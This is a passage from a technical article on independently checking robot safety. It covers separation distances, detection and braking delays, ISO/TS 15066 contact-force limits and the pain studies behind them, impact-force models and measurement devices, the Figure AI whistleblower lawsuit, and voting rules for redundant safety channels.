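This adds only the person's 0.9 metres, although the report defines C as the sum of both allowances. With the robot's 0.25 metres included, the distance is 2.40 metres.

The missing 25 centimetres could make the robot fail the team's test, which required it to come to a standstill before the distance between the two targets fell below 1.15 metres, the full value of C. The person and robot can close 1.25 metres between detection and standstill, so a stop triggered at 2.15 metres could leave them 0.90 metres apart. The mistake may be only in the printed calculation, since the report's description of the software includes both allowances.

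The robot passed at 0.5 metres per second, both when the monitor assumed a fixed speed of 2.0 metres per second for the person and when it used measured speeds. It also passed at 1.0 metre per second with measured speeds. At 2.0 metres per second, it was still moving when the distance reached 1.15 metres, so it failed to keep the required margin, though there was no collision.

Szabo and colleagues suggest that uncertainty in the mannequin's position could explain the failure. The missing 25 centimetres could also explain it, if the software left them out too. The deceleration value may also have contributed. The team measured 5 metres per second squared, but the lower bound of their confidence interval was 4.55. Using the lower value would add about 2 centimetres to S at a robot speed of 0.5 metres per second, and up to 12 centimetres at 2.0.

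### Finding delays from stopping positions

NIST's staff couldn't time events inside the robot's controller, so they worked out the delays from where the robot stopped. They placed a light-beam sensor beside its path and had the robot stop whenever it broke the beam. The sensor responded in 0.3 milliseconds, so nearly all the delay came from the robot. At speed v, the distance from the beam to the stopping point is

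d = v × t(robot) + v² / 2a

The reaction part of the stopping distance grows in proportion to speed and the braking part grows with the square of speed, so separating the two takes runs at several speeds. The team fitted a curve to stopping positions at speeds up to 2 metres per second and obtained a robot reaction time of 0.113 seconds and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared. These values predict stopping distances of 0.213 metres at 1 metre per second and 0.626 metres at 2 metres per second. The measured distances were 0.215 and 0.628 metres, each within about 2 millimetres of the prediction.

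The team then repeated the runs with the laser scanners triggering the stop. A detection delay makes the robot travel further by v × t(detection), so the slope of this extra distance against speed is the delay, which was 0.251 seconds. The two delays total 0.364 seconds, which would add 95 centimetres to the separation distance at the walking and robot speeds used earlier. Szabo and colleagues said this was too slow for real use. They had not tried to speed up the data links, and the stop command ran as a low-priority task on the robot's controller.

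The detection delay, given as 0.251 seconds, is harder to confirm than the robot's. At 1 metre per second, it should move the stopping point by 25 centimetres, but the printed positions for the two sets of runs never differ by more than about 2 centimetres. The report calls these positions "normalized", so the team may have subtracted the delay before printing them. The scanner runs went no faster than 1.5 metres per second because the robot was running out of track, so the team did not measure the detection delay at 2.0 metres per second, the speed at which the robot failed.

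This method is useful for an outside inspector because it needs no access to the controller's software. However, a fitted slope gives only an average delay. The team added a 99.9 percent confidence interval, which raises the total to 0.40 seconds, just under the 0.41 they used in the formula. That interval covers only the uncertainty in the average, so a single stop could take longer, for example if the person appears just after a scan or the controller is busy.

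### Timing a camera system

In *Analysis of Different Human Body Recognition Methods and Latency Determination* (2020), Bricher and Müller described a test to find the longest delay directly. The robot's controller switched on a light bulb in view of the camera. The camera's computer detected the flash, ran its usual search for people, and sent the result through a safety controller to the robot, which slowed down. Because the robot's controller also recorded when the robot reacted, the test didn't need synchronised clocks.

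They triggered the flash just after the camera had taken a picture, which is the worst moment. The computer then has to finish processing the old picture, which doesn't show the flash, before it can take and process a new one, so the processing time counts twice. A designer who times one pass through the software and adds the network delay will greatly underestimate the total delay.

On an ordinary two-core processor, the slowest method took up to 22 seconds, in which a person could walk 35 metres. A graphics processor with 1,920 cores cut the time to about 0.8 seconds.

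In 2025 they published new maximum delays for four kinds of software and measured position errors against a motion-capture system. Their robot slows to a speed at which contact is meant to be harmless instead of stopping, so they leave out the braking distance. The table combines their errors along three axes into one straight-line distance:

| What the software finds | Longest delay | Person's travel | Position error | Sum |
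|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joints of the body | 305 ms | 0.49 m | 0.25 m | 0.74 m |
| A box around the body | 370 ms | 0.59 m | 0.93 m | 1.52 m |
| The body's outline | 559 ms | 0.89 m | 0.64 m | 1.53 m |
| Outlines of separate body parts | 812 ms | 1.30 m | 0.19 m | 1.49 m |

The most accurate method needs about twice the separation distance of the fastest one, because its extra half second of delay adds far more distance than its accuracy removes. The errors for the box and the whole outline are probably overestimates, since the nearest point on the body was often some way from the nearest motion-capture marker.

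However, the position errors are all too small to use as safety margins. Bricher and Müller calculated each one by adding the standard deviation to the average offset, and if errors follow a normal distribution, about one in six will be larger than that. The joint-finding software also had trouble with partly hidden limbs, and no value of Zd can make up for the software missing a person entirely.

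Faster graphics processors won't remove the whole delay. The maximum delays from 2025 are about as long as those from 2020, despite a more powerful processor. In the earlier tests, passing the message to the robot and changing its speed took about 200 milliseconds, during which a person and a robot closing at 2.6 metres per second would get 52 centimetres nearer to each other. Newer detection software should be quicker than the networks in these tests, but it wouldn't shorten that part of the delay.

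A light bulb is also easier to detect than a person. If the software misses someone in the first picture and finds them in the next, the real delay is a full cycle longer than the bulb test shows. *Assessing latency cascades* (Rinaldi, Menolotto and colleagues, 2024) describes tests with 23 people under various lighting conditions, with a proximity sensor as the timing reference. The team, from University College Cork and partner institutions, measured the overall delay from an AI vision system, through a typical industrial network, to the robot's safety trigger, and identified which subsystems were the bottlenecks. Because people differ in ways that a light bulb doesn't, these measurements are closer to what a factory needs to know.

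### Fewer false stops, more delay

A noisy sensor will sometimes stop the robot when the person is still far enough away. The usual remedy is to average several readings, which reduces the noise but adds delay.

Suppose a camera measures the distance between a person and a robot 30 times a second with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, and a worker stands 10 centimetres beyond the stopping distance. About one reading in 44 will fall below the stopping distance by chance, so the robot will stop within a second or two. Averaging the last four readings halves the standard deviation to 2.5 centimetres. Only about one average in 30,000 then falls below the stopping distance, or one every 17 minutes.

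But the four readings are on average 1.5 frames, or 50 milliseconds, old. If the person and robot approach each other at 2.6 metres per second, the averaged distance is 13 centimetres too long, and the designer has to add this to the stopping distance. Averaging also reduces noise, so with a margin of three standard deviations, Zd falls from 15 centimetres to 7.5. The stopping distance therefore grows by a net 5.5 centimetres, which leaves the worker only 4.5 centimetres outside it. About one average in 28 will now fall below the stopping distance, so the worker is no better off than before.

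With a faster camera taking 120 readings a second, averaging four readings adds only 12.5 milliseconds of delay, or 3 centimetres, and the stopping distance shrinks by about 4 centimetres. As with position checks, averaging works only if successive errors are independent.

Some software instead waits for several detections in a row before it reports a person. At 30 pictures a second, requiring three adds 67 milliseconds to the delay and 17 centimetres to the separation distance. It also makes the software more likely to miss someone. If it finds a person in 90 percent of pictures, it has a 73 percent chance of finding them in all of the first three, and each failure restarts the count. A safer design stops the robot on the first detection and uses the longer wait only before letting it restart.

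NIST's tracker used a Kalman filter, which predicts each new position from the estimated speed and then corrects the prediction with the new measurement. It lags less than a plain average while a person walks steadily. If the person suddenly turns toward the robot, however, the filter keeps predicting the old course until enough new measurements correct it. Staff could tune the filter to respond faster, but this lets through more noise.

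### Fixed or measured speeds

A monitor can use fixed worst-case speeds or the speeds it measures. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) rearranges the separation formula to give the highest speed at which the robot may approach a person at distance S:

v(max) = √(vh² + (a × tr)² + 2a × (S − C)) − a × tr − vh

With NIST's reaction time and deceleration, the full C of 1.15 metres and a person 2.40 metres away, the robot may move at up to 0.50 metres per second if the monitor assumes the person is moving at 2.0 metres per second. The limit rises to 0.74 metres per second if the assumed speed is 1.6 metres per second. If the monitor measures the person's speed as zero, the limit is 2.04 metres per second, about four times the limit when it assumes 2.0.

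A separation distance based on a person's measured speed can be too short if they start moving. For a robot at 0.5 metres per second, measuring the person's speed as zero reduces the separation from 2.40 to 1.38 metres. If the person then accelerates toward the robot at 3 metres per second squared, they will cover 39 centimetres before the robot stops. The formula doesn't account for this movement, so the movement uses up a third of the allowance for reach and position error. A designer can avoid the problem by including the fastest plausible acceleration in the formula, or by setting a minimum for the person's speed.

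Measured speeds also have errors. If each position is uncertain by 5 centimetres, a speed calculated from two positions 100 milliseconds apart is uncertain by 0.7 metres per second, nearly half of walking pace. A sensible compromise is to keep the fixed walking speed for the person and use a measured speed for the robot, since an outside sensor can determine the robot's speed more precisely. This still lets a slow robot work closer to people than a fast one.

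Adjusting the separation distance to the situation has practical benefits. In *An experimental evaluation of robot stopping approaches for improving fluency*, 27 volunteers repeatedly walked into the workspace of a Franka arm. Work flowed significantly better when the system rescaled its safety zones during operation. Bricher and Müller adjusted the robot's speed to its distance from each body part, which cut the time for a job by up to 15 percent. By contrast, the draft rule that NIST tested didn't account for the direction of movement, so when a person walked away, the robot stayed still until they were far enough off.

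A simpler rule can recover much of the benefit. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, the robot stops at an inner boundary, runs at full speed beyond an outer one, and increases its speed linearly with distance between them. The paper uses a linear rule partly because a safety assessor can easily understand it. With the values above, a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second and a robot limited to 1 metre per second, the boundaries would lie at 1.81 and 2.64 metres. Halfway between them, the linear rule allows 0.50 metres per second and the full formula 0.53. The formula allows a higher speed throughout the range between the boundaries, so the simpler rule is always the more cautious one, and it makes the robot only slightly slower.

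## Checking contact force

A camera can show that a gripper is touching someone's hand, but not whether it is pressing with 20 newtons or 200. To measure that force directly, an outside instrument has to be at the point of contact. Nobody can put an instrument between a robot and everyone it might bump into, so most independent force checks are tests in which an engineer places a measuring device where a hand or shoulder would be, runs the robot into it and compares the reading with a limit.

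Contact force tests matter most for robots that use power and force limiting, which allows contact but keeps its force and pressure below set limits. These robots may have no fence or scanner to prevent contact with people.

### Brief impacts and sustained clamping

In a brief impact, which standards call "transient" contact, the robot hits a body part that is free to move away, and the contact lasts less than half a second. In sustained clamping, or "quasi-static" contact, the robot presses a body part against something solid, such as a table, and the force continues.

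ISO/TS 15066 limits clamping force to 140 newtons on the hand, 160 on the forearm, 110 on the abdomen and 65 on the face, according to the values reproduced in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023). For most of the body, the limits for brief impacts are twice as high, for example 280 newtons on the hand, but the specification gives no such allowance for the face or skull. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 adopted these limits unchanged.

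There are also limits on pressure, because a corner hurts more than a flat surface at the same force. For the back of the hand, the limit is 190 to 200 newtons per square centimetre. A contact patch of 0.6 square centimetres reaches 190 at 114 newtons, even if the force spreads evenly. A tool with a small edge can therefore fail the pressure test at a lower force than a blunt tool that passes the force test.

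### Where the limits come from

The pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed a small metal block against 29 points on the bodies of 100 adults until each person felt pain. The force limits rest on weaker evidence. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) calls them preliminary because they are estimates from the literature.

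Behrens and colleagues tested 112 people at 28 points on the body. To test clamping, an operator turned a crank that pushed a probe into the body at a millimetre per second, and the volunteer released the probe with a switch when the pressure became slightly painful. To test impacts, a pendulum of 6.5 or 16.5 kilograms struck the same point repeatedly, a little faster each time, until the volunteer reported pain.

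Pain thresholds varied widely between people. When a blunt probe clamped the back of the hand, pain began at 114 newtons on average, with a standard deviation of 50 newtons. Men had higher thresholds than women in several body regions, so the team calculated its proposed limits for a workforce that is 70 percent male.

Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, ran a similar clamping test on 40 men in their twenties, but continued until the volunteers could bear no more pain. The table compares the 75th percentiles from both studies, in newtons.

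| Body part | Current clamping limit | Limit proposed by Behrens and colleagues | Pain begins, Han and colleagues | Most pain bearable, Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back of the hand | 140 | 150 | 87 to 96 | 437 to 460 |
| Forearm muscle | 160 | 100 | 45 | 236 |
| Upper-arm muscle | 150 | 100 | 59 | 307 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 60 | 37 | 149 |
| Jaw muscle | 65 | 40 | 36 | 110 |
| Thigh muscle | 220 | 140 | 87 | 261 |

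If a force limit is set at the 75th percentile of pain thresholds, three in four people feel at least slight pain at that force. Behrens and colleagues chose this percentile because the existing pressure limits use it. By their measurements, the current force limit is about right for the back of the hand but more than 50 percent too high for most of the other body parts in the table.

Contact can be painful without causing injury. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising and swelling begin at roughly three times the force at which pain begins. Han and colleagues saw some redness and minor bruising at the most pain their volunteers could bear, but nobody needed hospital treatment. They argue that these results support higher limits, which would let robots move faster. Higher limits may be reasonable for the healthy young men who volunteered, but this sample can't show how the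 same force would affect an older worker.

The doubling for brief impacts also seems to hold only on average. In the 112-person study, the blunt-impact limits averaged 1.8 times the clamping limits, but the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.7 across the body. The shape of the robot matters too. In *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, Han, Park and colleagues (2024) struck 37 men on the upper arm with a pendulum. The 75th percentile of the pain threshold was 272 newtons for a rounded cylinder and 168 for a wedge. Behrens and colleagues had found 115 with a foam pad and the arm strapped in place. All three are below the current limit of 300.

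Much of the other evidence also comes from men. Park, Han and colleagues (2019) tested 90 Korean men in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*. None of these studies included children, who would also be near a household robot.

### Estimating an impact before testing it

A simple model predicts the force of an impact from the robot's speed. It treats the robot and the body part it hits as two masses, with a spring between them representing the soft tissue. As the robot pushes in, it slows down and the body part speeds up. The force peaks when both move at the same speed, because the spring is then most compressed.

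Let v be the robot's speed just before contact, m(R) its effective mass and m(H) the effective mass of the body part. Because momentum stays the same, the shared speed at maximum compression is m(R)v / (m(R) + m(H)). The kinetic energy lost by then is ½μv², where μ is the combined effective mass:

μ = m(R) × m(H) / (m(R) + m(H))

A spring with stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores an energy of F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives

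F = v × √(μk)

Zanella and colleagues point out that it makes no difference whether the two bodies bounce apart afterwards, since the peak has already passed.

In ISO/TS 15066, a human hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre. For a robot mass of 10 kilograms, the reduced mass μ is 0.566 kilograms. The peak force is then 52 newtons at 0.25 metres per second and 206 newtons at 1 metre per second, both below the 280 newtons allowed.

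But the 0.6 kilograms applies only if the hand can move freely. If the person's arm is stiff, some of its mass also resists the blow. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann, 2024) uses 5.6 kilograms for the whole arm, the sum of the standard's values for the hand, forearm and upper arm. If the hand lies on a table under the robot, it can't move away, so its effective mass is practically infinite and μ equals the robot's mass.

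| Situation | μ | Force at 0.25 m/s | Force at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand moves freely | 0.57 kg | 52 N | 206 N |
| Whole arm behind the hand | 3.6 kg | 130 N | 519 N |
| Hand against a table | 10 kg | 217 N | 866 N |

When a person's hand is against a table, the robot would have to stay below 0.32 metres per second to meet the limit for a brief impact, and below 0.16 metres per second to meet the limit for clamping.

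Which limit applies is disputed when a robot traps a hand and backs off after a tenth of a second. The hand cannot recoil, as in clamping, but the contact is brief. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) show that the definitions in ISO/TS 15066 conflict on this case. They calculate that the UR10e is allowed to move at 1.25 metres per second if the integrator treats the contact as an ordinary brief impact on a free hand, but at only 0.28 metres per second if the integrator treats the hand as immovable. They did not test the higher speed because they expected the force to exceed the 500 newtons that their instrument could take.

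The robot's mass is also less certain than it looks. The standard's rule is half the mass of all moving parts plus the load. Kirschner and colleagues obtained 10.9 kilograms for the UR10e this way, while Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020), in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, used a moving mass of about 30 kilograms for the same model, which gives 15. Nor is the effective mass really constant, because a folded arm resists a push differently from a stretched one. A more detailed formula accounts for this:

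1/m(R) = uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u

Here u is the direction of impact, M describes the inertia of the joints in the current posture, and J converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point. For a Franka Emika arm, Kirschner and colleagues obtained 2.9 kilograms with this formula and 5.5 kilograms with the simple rule.

### Measuring with an artificial body part

These tests use a pressure-force measurement device. IFA, the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, developed one that uses springs and plastic plates to imitate how different parts of the body compress. For a hand, the spring has a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre. A force sensor measures the total force, and pressure sensors record how it spreads over the contact surface.

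The test method is set out in ISO/PAS 5672 (ISO, 2023), which is written for people who install, run or use such robots and for makers of measuring devices. It covers professional use in industry and services. It does not cover consumer or medical robots, although ISO notes that the methods can be used on them where appropriate.

An engineer first chooses the contact points by finding places where the robot could trap or hit someone, then identifies the worst combination of speed, posture and shape at each place. The surface that hurts the person may be on the robot, such as the corner of a gripper, or in the surroundings, such as a table edge that the robot pushes a hand against. The specification has separate instructions for preparing the two kinds of test.

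The second choice is how to mount the device. A rigid support suits clamping, since the table behind a real hand wouldn't move either. For an impact on a free body part, a rigidly mounted device gives too high a reading because it can't recoil. ISO/PAS 5672 therefore allows either a device whose measuring unit can move or a fixed device whose readings are converted afterwards.

The two-mass model shows how large that conversion can be. For a free hand, the fixed reading has to be multiplied by

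√(m(H) / (m(H) + m(R)))

A fixed device measures force independently, but converting its reading requires an estimate of the robot's mass. For a 10-kilogram robot, the conversion factor is 0.24, which reduces a reading of 866 newtons to 206. For a 15-kilogram robot, the factor is 0.20 and the result is 170 newtons. IFA instead bases its corrections on tests with groups of people and accounts for the body part, posture and collision speed. A movable device needs no conversion, but its moving part must have the right mass and slide with little friction.

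The engineer then repeats each impact. Svarny and colleagues hit their measuring device three times at each combination of position and speed, and the UR10e's results had an average standard deviation of 1.1 newtons. The device's own error was up to 3 newtons. Rustler and colleagues' results varied much more, because the arm did not always hit the device squarely and the stop command came at slightly different times. Their 60 impacts with the same arm model at 0.4 metres per second averaged 98 newtons, with a standard deviation of 44.

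That spread weakens the claim by Rustler and colleagues that their calculated force of 175 newtons is conservative. They call it conservative because it is higher than the average measured force. A layer of foam on the device lowered the readings by about 20 percent, and correcting for it raises the average to 117 newtons and the standard deviation to 53. If the forces followed a normal distribution, about one impact in seven would exceed 175 newtons, and a safety estimate has to cover those harder impacts too.

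Filtering can also hide a peak. In the two-mass model, the force reaches its maximum after

t = (π/2) × √(μ/k)

This is 4 milliseconds for the free hand and 18 for the hand against a table. Averaging the signal over 5 milliseconds makes the measured peak about 13 percent too low for the free hand, but less than 1 percent too low for the supported one. Behrens and colleagues recorded their impacts 10,000 times a second and filtered the signal lightly. For slow clamping, 100 readings a second were enough.

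Pressure is harder to measure than force. In the same study, the force sensors had a maximum error of about 2 percent, compared with up to 10 percent for the pressure film. In the 2024 pendulum tests, Han and colleagues had to discard their pressure data because the film didn't cover the whole contact surface and probably responded too slowly to record the peak.

It is sensible to subtract the measurement uncertainty from the force limit before comparing the measured force with the result. If the device, the variation between repeats and the filter together leave an uncertainty of 10 newtons, a hand-clamping test with a 140-newton limit should pass only below 130 newtons. The choice of contact point often matters much more than a few newtons of instrument error.

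### How well the estimate matches the measurements

Svarny and colleagues drove a UR10e and a KUKA arm down onto a measuring device 934 times. At the same speed, the force varied by more than 100 percent within an arm's workspace and was higher close to the base. They fitted an equation to the UR10e's results. At 0.3 metres per second and a height of 14 centimetres, it gives 454 newtons 61 centimetres from the base and 274 newtons 89 centimetres from it. The standard's formula, with a robot mass of 15 kilograms and an immovable hand, gives 318 newtons at both distances.

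So the formula makes the robot needlessly slow in one place and allows too much force in another. Kirschner and colleagues found both errors when they tested four commercial arms. They set each arm to a speed at which the formula predicted a force of no more than 280 newtons on an immovable hand. The UR10e produced 316 newtons at one position and 230 at another, and an arm from Techman reached 427. For the back and shoulder, the formula mostly overestimated the force.

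The detailed mass formula didn't solve the problem. With the Franka arm's mass at 2.9 kilograms, the calculation allowed a speed of 0.55 metres per second, and the arm hit the device with up to 413 newtons. One likely reason is that the model treats the robot as a coasting mass and leaves out the motors, which may keep pushing until the controller reacts. The estimate is useful for choosing the speed of the first test, but it can't replace the test.

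Kirschner and colleagues needed about 52 minutes to find a safe speed by testing one contact point and one body part, or more than five hours for three points and two body parts. They argue that repeating this after every change makes flexible robot cells uneconomical. A map of measured forces can reduce the testing. Svarny and colleagues fitted their equation to only nine positions and three speeds, and it underestimated the other measurements by at most 3.7 percent for the UR10e and 9.3 percent for the KUKA arm, so they suggest adding 10 percent to every prediction. Such a map holds only for the robot, settings, contact point and direction of motion that the engineer tested.

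### How a robot infers contact from its motors

Many arms detect collisions when joint torque differs from what their model predicts. Some estimate the torque from motor current, while others have a torque sensor in each joint.

The obvious calculation needs the joint's acceleration, which is very noisy when a computer derives it from encoder readings. A common method uses momentum instead. For a single joint with inertia I and speed ω, the momentum is Iω. The controller keeps a running total of the momentum that the joint should have, and scales the difference by a gain K to estimate the contact torque:

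τ(contact) = K × (Iω − expected momentum)

At each step, it updates the expected momentum by adding

(τ(motor) − τ(gravity) − τ(friction) + τ(contact)) × Δt

The estimate lags the true contact torque by about 1/K, where K is the gain, so a gain of 50 per second gives a delay of about 20 milliseconds. A higher gain shortens the delay but lets through more noise. For a whole arm, the calculation covers all the joints together, including how each joint's motion affects the others. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the robot stops or backs away.

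Here too, the controller counts a load missing from its settings as contact. A 2-kilogram load held 80 centimetres from the shoulder adds 16 newton-metres to the torque estimate for that joint. Friction in the gears changes with temperature and wear, and the controller also counts errors in its friction model as contact.

Where the contact occurs also matters, because a joint registers torque, not force. A threshold of 10 newton-metres corresponds to a push of 10 newtons one metre from the joint's axis, but 50 newtons at 20 centimetres. A push directly toward the axis produces no torque at that joint, so the controller depends on other joints to detect it. To convert torque into force, the controller has to locate the contact on the arm.

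Even with a perfect model, the estimate would come too late for the first force peak. In the two-mass model, the force on a free hand peaks after 4 milliseconds, when an estimate with a 20-millisecond delay has registered at most a fifth of the torque. The force peaks later on softer tissue, after 28 to 41 milliseconds on average in the pendulum tests on the upper arm and thigh, but the robot still has to brake within that time. When Svarny and colleagues lowered the KUKA arm's collision threshold from 30 to 10 newton-metres, the peak force fell by only about 5 percent.

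Collision detection helps more after the contact force peaks. The UR10e bounced off the device, so the impact was brief even though the device couldn't move away. The KUKA arm stayed in contact and oscillated. If the lower limit for clamping applies only to the KUKA arm, this difference in reaction alone doubles the force the UR10e is allowed to exert.

An external force sensor can reveal errors that don't show in the robot's own force estimate. An engineer can have the arm press slowly on a load cell, a calibrated force sensor, at several places and in several directions, and record the load cell's reading alongside the robot's estimate. A constant difference between the two suggests a wrong load or zero point. If the difference grows in proportion to the force, the likely cause is a wrong scale factor or contact location. If it changes sign when the arm reverses, friction is the first cause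 to check. The engineer should also compare the two in a fast impact, because the robot's estimate can match the load cell in every slow test and still miss the peak force of an impact.

Impact forces can also exceed a limit that a user sets in software. Svarny and colleagues ran their UR10e with its tool force limited to 120 newtons. At speeds of no more than 0.4 metres per second, 21 of 345 impacts still exceeded the measuring device's 500-newton range, which is more than four times the limit.

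### Continuous measurement

A test can't catch a fault that appears the next day, so some applications need a force sensor that stays in place. The easiest place to put one is under the object the robot works on. The hip robot's strain gauges between the bone and its clamp worked roughly like this, although they were there to detect slipping. A fixture mounted on load cells can measure how hard a robot presses on a part and stop the robot if the force is too high. It also detects a hand trapped against that part, but not a blow to someone's shoulder half a metre away.

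A force plate measures the forces on whatever stands on it. Under a fixed arm, it registers forces from contact anywhere on the arm, but also from the arm's own motion. If 20 kilograms of moving parts accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, the plate records 40 newtons even with nobody near the arm. Software can subtract the force caused by motion, but if it uses acceleration data from the robot's encoders, the check is no longer fully independent.

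Force plates in the floor could also measure how hard a standing humanoid pushes against a person, but the robot and the person would have to stand on separate plates. On a shared plate, the push on the person and the equal push back on the robot cancel out, so the plate shows no sideways force.

Sensing skins come closest to measuring contact wherever it happens. Rustler and colleagues covered a UR10e with 11 soft pads that detect a touch from the air pressure inside them. The skin doesn't depend on motor torque or a friction model, so it can detect contacts that the controller misses. It can work as an independent check if its stop signal goes directly to the brakes. But the pads are not equally sensitive all over, and Rustler and colleagues did not trust them to measure force. They used the skin only to detect a contact and find which link was touched, then calculated the force from the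 robot's own speed and estimated mass.

The robot kept going if the calculated force was below the limit. At 0.6 metres per second, this cut the time for a test task from 14.5 seconds, when the robot stopped at every touch, to 8 seconds. Rustler and colleagues acknowledge that the robot could continue after a dangerous impact if the calculation used the wrong mass or the wrong link. A skin that always stops the robot is slower but doesn't have this problem.

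Rustler and colleagues' system took a median of 0.22 seconds to stop the robot after a contact. They consider this safe because it is less than the half-second that defines a brief impact, but that reasoning is weak because the force peaks within a few hundredths of a second. The robot also travelled 1.5 centimetres after detecting contact with a hanging bucket, which could swing away, whereas a hand on a table could not have moved out of the way. Skins are therefore best at ending a contact quickly, while low speed, low mass and soft padding have to limit the first peak.

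### The Figure AI lawsuit

A California court case shows why published force measurements matter for humanoids. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Gruendel alleges that Figure fired him days after he warned executives that its robots were dangerous.

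Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* reports that Gruendel ran impact tests on the Figure 02 robot and allegedly measured impacts twenty times higher than the threshold of pain. Gruendel also estimated that the robot could produce more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. The suit also claims that, in a separate incident, a malfunctioning robot narrowly missed an employee and cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door.

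Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson said the company dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would "thoroughly discredit" the claims in court. *Engineer says he was fired after warning* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Gruendel is seeking damages and a jury trial. No ruling or settlement appears to have been publicly reported as of early December 2026, so the claims remain unproven.

The press accounts don't give the speed of the robot's limb, the part that struck the instrument or the pain threshold that Gruendel used. The threshold alone makes a large difference, because twenty times the clamping limit would be 1,300 newtons for the face and 2,600 for the forehead. Both are far beyond the 500-newton range of the devices that Svarny and Kirschner used, so the choice of instrument would matter too.

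An independent laboratory could settle much of the technical dispute by striking a suitable measuring device with the robot's hands, forearms and head at measured speeds and publishing the force curves. It would need to test the robot in normal operation and with the faults that could make it move unexpectedly, because a robot that is safe in normal operation may be dangerous when a fault occurs. The results would show how much force the robot can exert and whether its safety functions limit that force. The court would still have to decide why Figure dismissed Gruendel.

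## Deciding what happens when the two accounts disagree

Suppose an arm reports that its tool is standing still while a ceiling camera measures it moving at 0.2 metres per second. A brake may be slipping, or the camera's mount may be working loose. The residual is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to determine which system is wrong.

A fixed reference can help to show which account is wrong. If the camera can also see a marker bolted to a pillar, and the marker seems to move at 0.2 metres per second too, the camera is probably at fault. If the marker stays still, the fault is more likely in the arm. But this check takes time, and a person may be within reach of the arm, so the designer has to choose a response that works before anyone knows the cause. The cautious choice is to act on the more dangerous reading, which is the higher speed or the shorter distance to a person.

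NVIDIA's *Safety Core Guide* applies the same principle to commands. The sample program that stands in for the Digit robot's controller collects incoming commands and evaluates them every 100 milliseconds. A command to stop overrides one to slow down, which overrides one to carry on.

The residual also needs its own alarm. Suppose the robot reports that its tool is 100 millimetres inside a boundary, and the camera measures it as 60 millimetres inside. Both readings are within the limit, but if the arm's residual rarely exceeds 3 millimetres, a 40-millimetre disagreement means at least one measurement is badly wrong, and the next measurement may be worse.

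### Voting rules

When each channel decides for itself whether the situation is dangerous, the designer needs a rule for combining the answers. Suppose each channel misses 1 percent of dangerous events and gives a false alarm in 0.1 percent of safe intervals. If the errors are independent and the robot stops when either channel alarms:

missed: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%

false: 1 − 0.999² ≈ 0.2%

If the robot stops only when both alarm:

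missed: 1 − 0.99² ≈ 2%

false: 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.0001%

Requiring both channels to call for a stop makes the robot less safe than using a single channel, because a miss by either one prevents the stop. With three channels and a rule that any two can stop the robot, the system misses about 0.03 percent of dangerous events and gives false alarms in 0.0003 percent of safe intervals. These low rates depend heavily on the channels' errors being independent.

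For redundant hardware, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* uses a common-cause factor of 10 percent, which it describes as conservative. Suppose 10 percent of detection errors also affect every channel at once, for example because a stack of pallets hides a person from all the sensors or a burst of sunlight triggers them all.

| Rule | Missed, independent errors | Missed, 10% shared | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, 10% shared |
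|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.2% | 0.19% |
| Both of two | 2% | 1.9% | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.0003% | 0.01% |

If the channels share a tenth of their errors, the "either" rule misses 11 times as many dangerous events as it would with independent errors, and the "both" rule gives 100 times as many false alarms. A two-out-of-three rule is then about as safe as "either", with roughly a twentieth of the false alarms. The main benefit of the third channel is therefore fewer unnecessary stops. If one of the three channels fails, the system should count its missing output as a vote to stop, so that an alarm from either remaining channel is enough to stop the robot.

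Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose each interval lasts a minute and one minute in 10,000 is dangerous, or about one every 21 eight-hour shifts. A million minutes will then include 100 dangerous ones. With independent errors, the "either" rule catches nearly all of them but also causes about 2,000 false stops, roughly 95 percent of all its stops. The "both" rule catches 98 and causes about one false stop. If a tenth of the errors are shared, the "both" rule causes about 100 false stops, which is half its total.

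These percentages mean little without the length of the interval they cover. A false-alarm rate of 0.2 percent per minute gives about one false stop per shift, while 0.2 percent per second gives about one every eight minutes. A buyer should ask for the number of false stops per hour.

For a fixed arm that can safely stand still, stopping when either channel alarms is the right rule for protecting people, because a false stop only wastes time. If stopping is itself dangerous, the designer can combine the "either" and "both" rules, for example by slowing the machine when one channel alarms and cutting power only when both do. Slowing has to protect people adequately by itself, because at least one channel will fail to alarm in about 2 percent of dangerous events.

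### Stop categories and graded responses

The electrical safety standard for machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* lists for the company's own arms. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the robot to a controlled stop and then removes power. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the drives powered. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning and systems, reports that the 2016 edition of the standard generally requires category 0 or 1 for emergency stops, but allows exceptions if keeping the power on prevents additional hazards and the system monitors the standstill.

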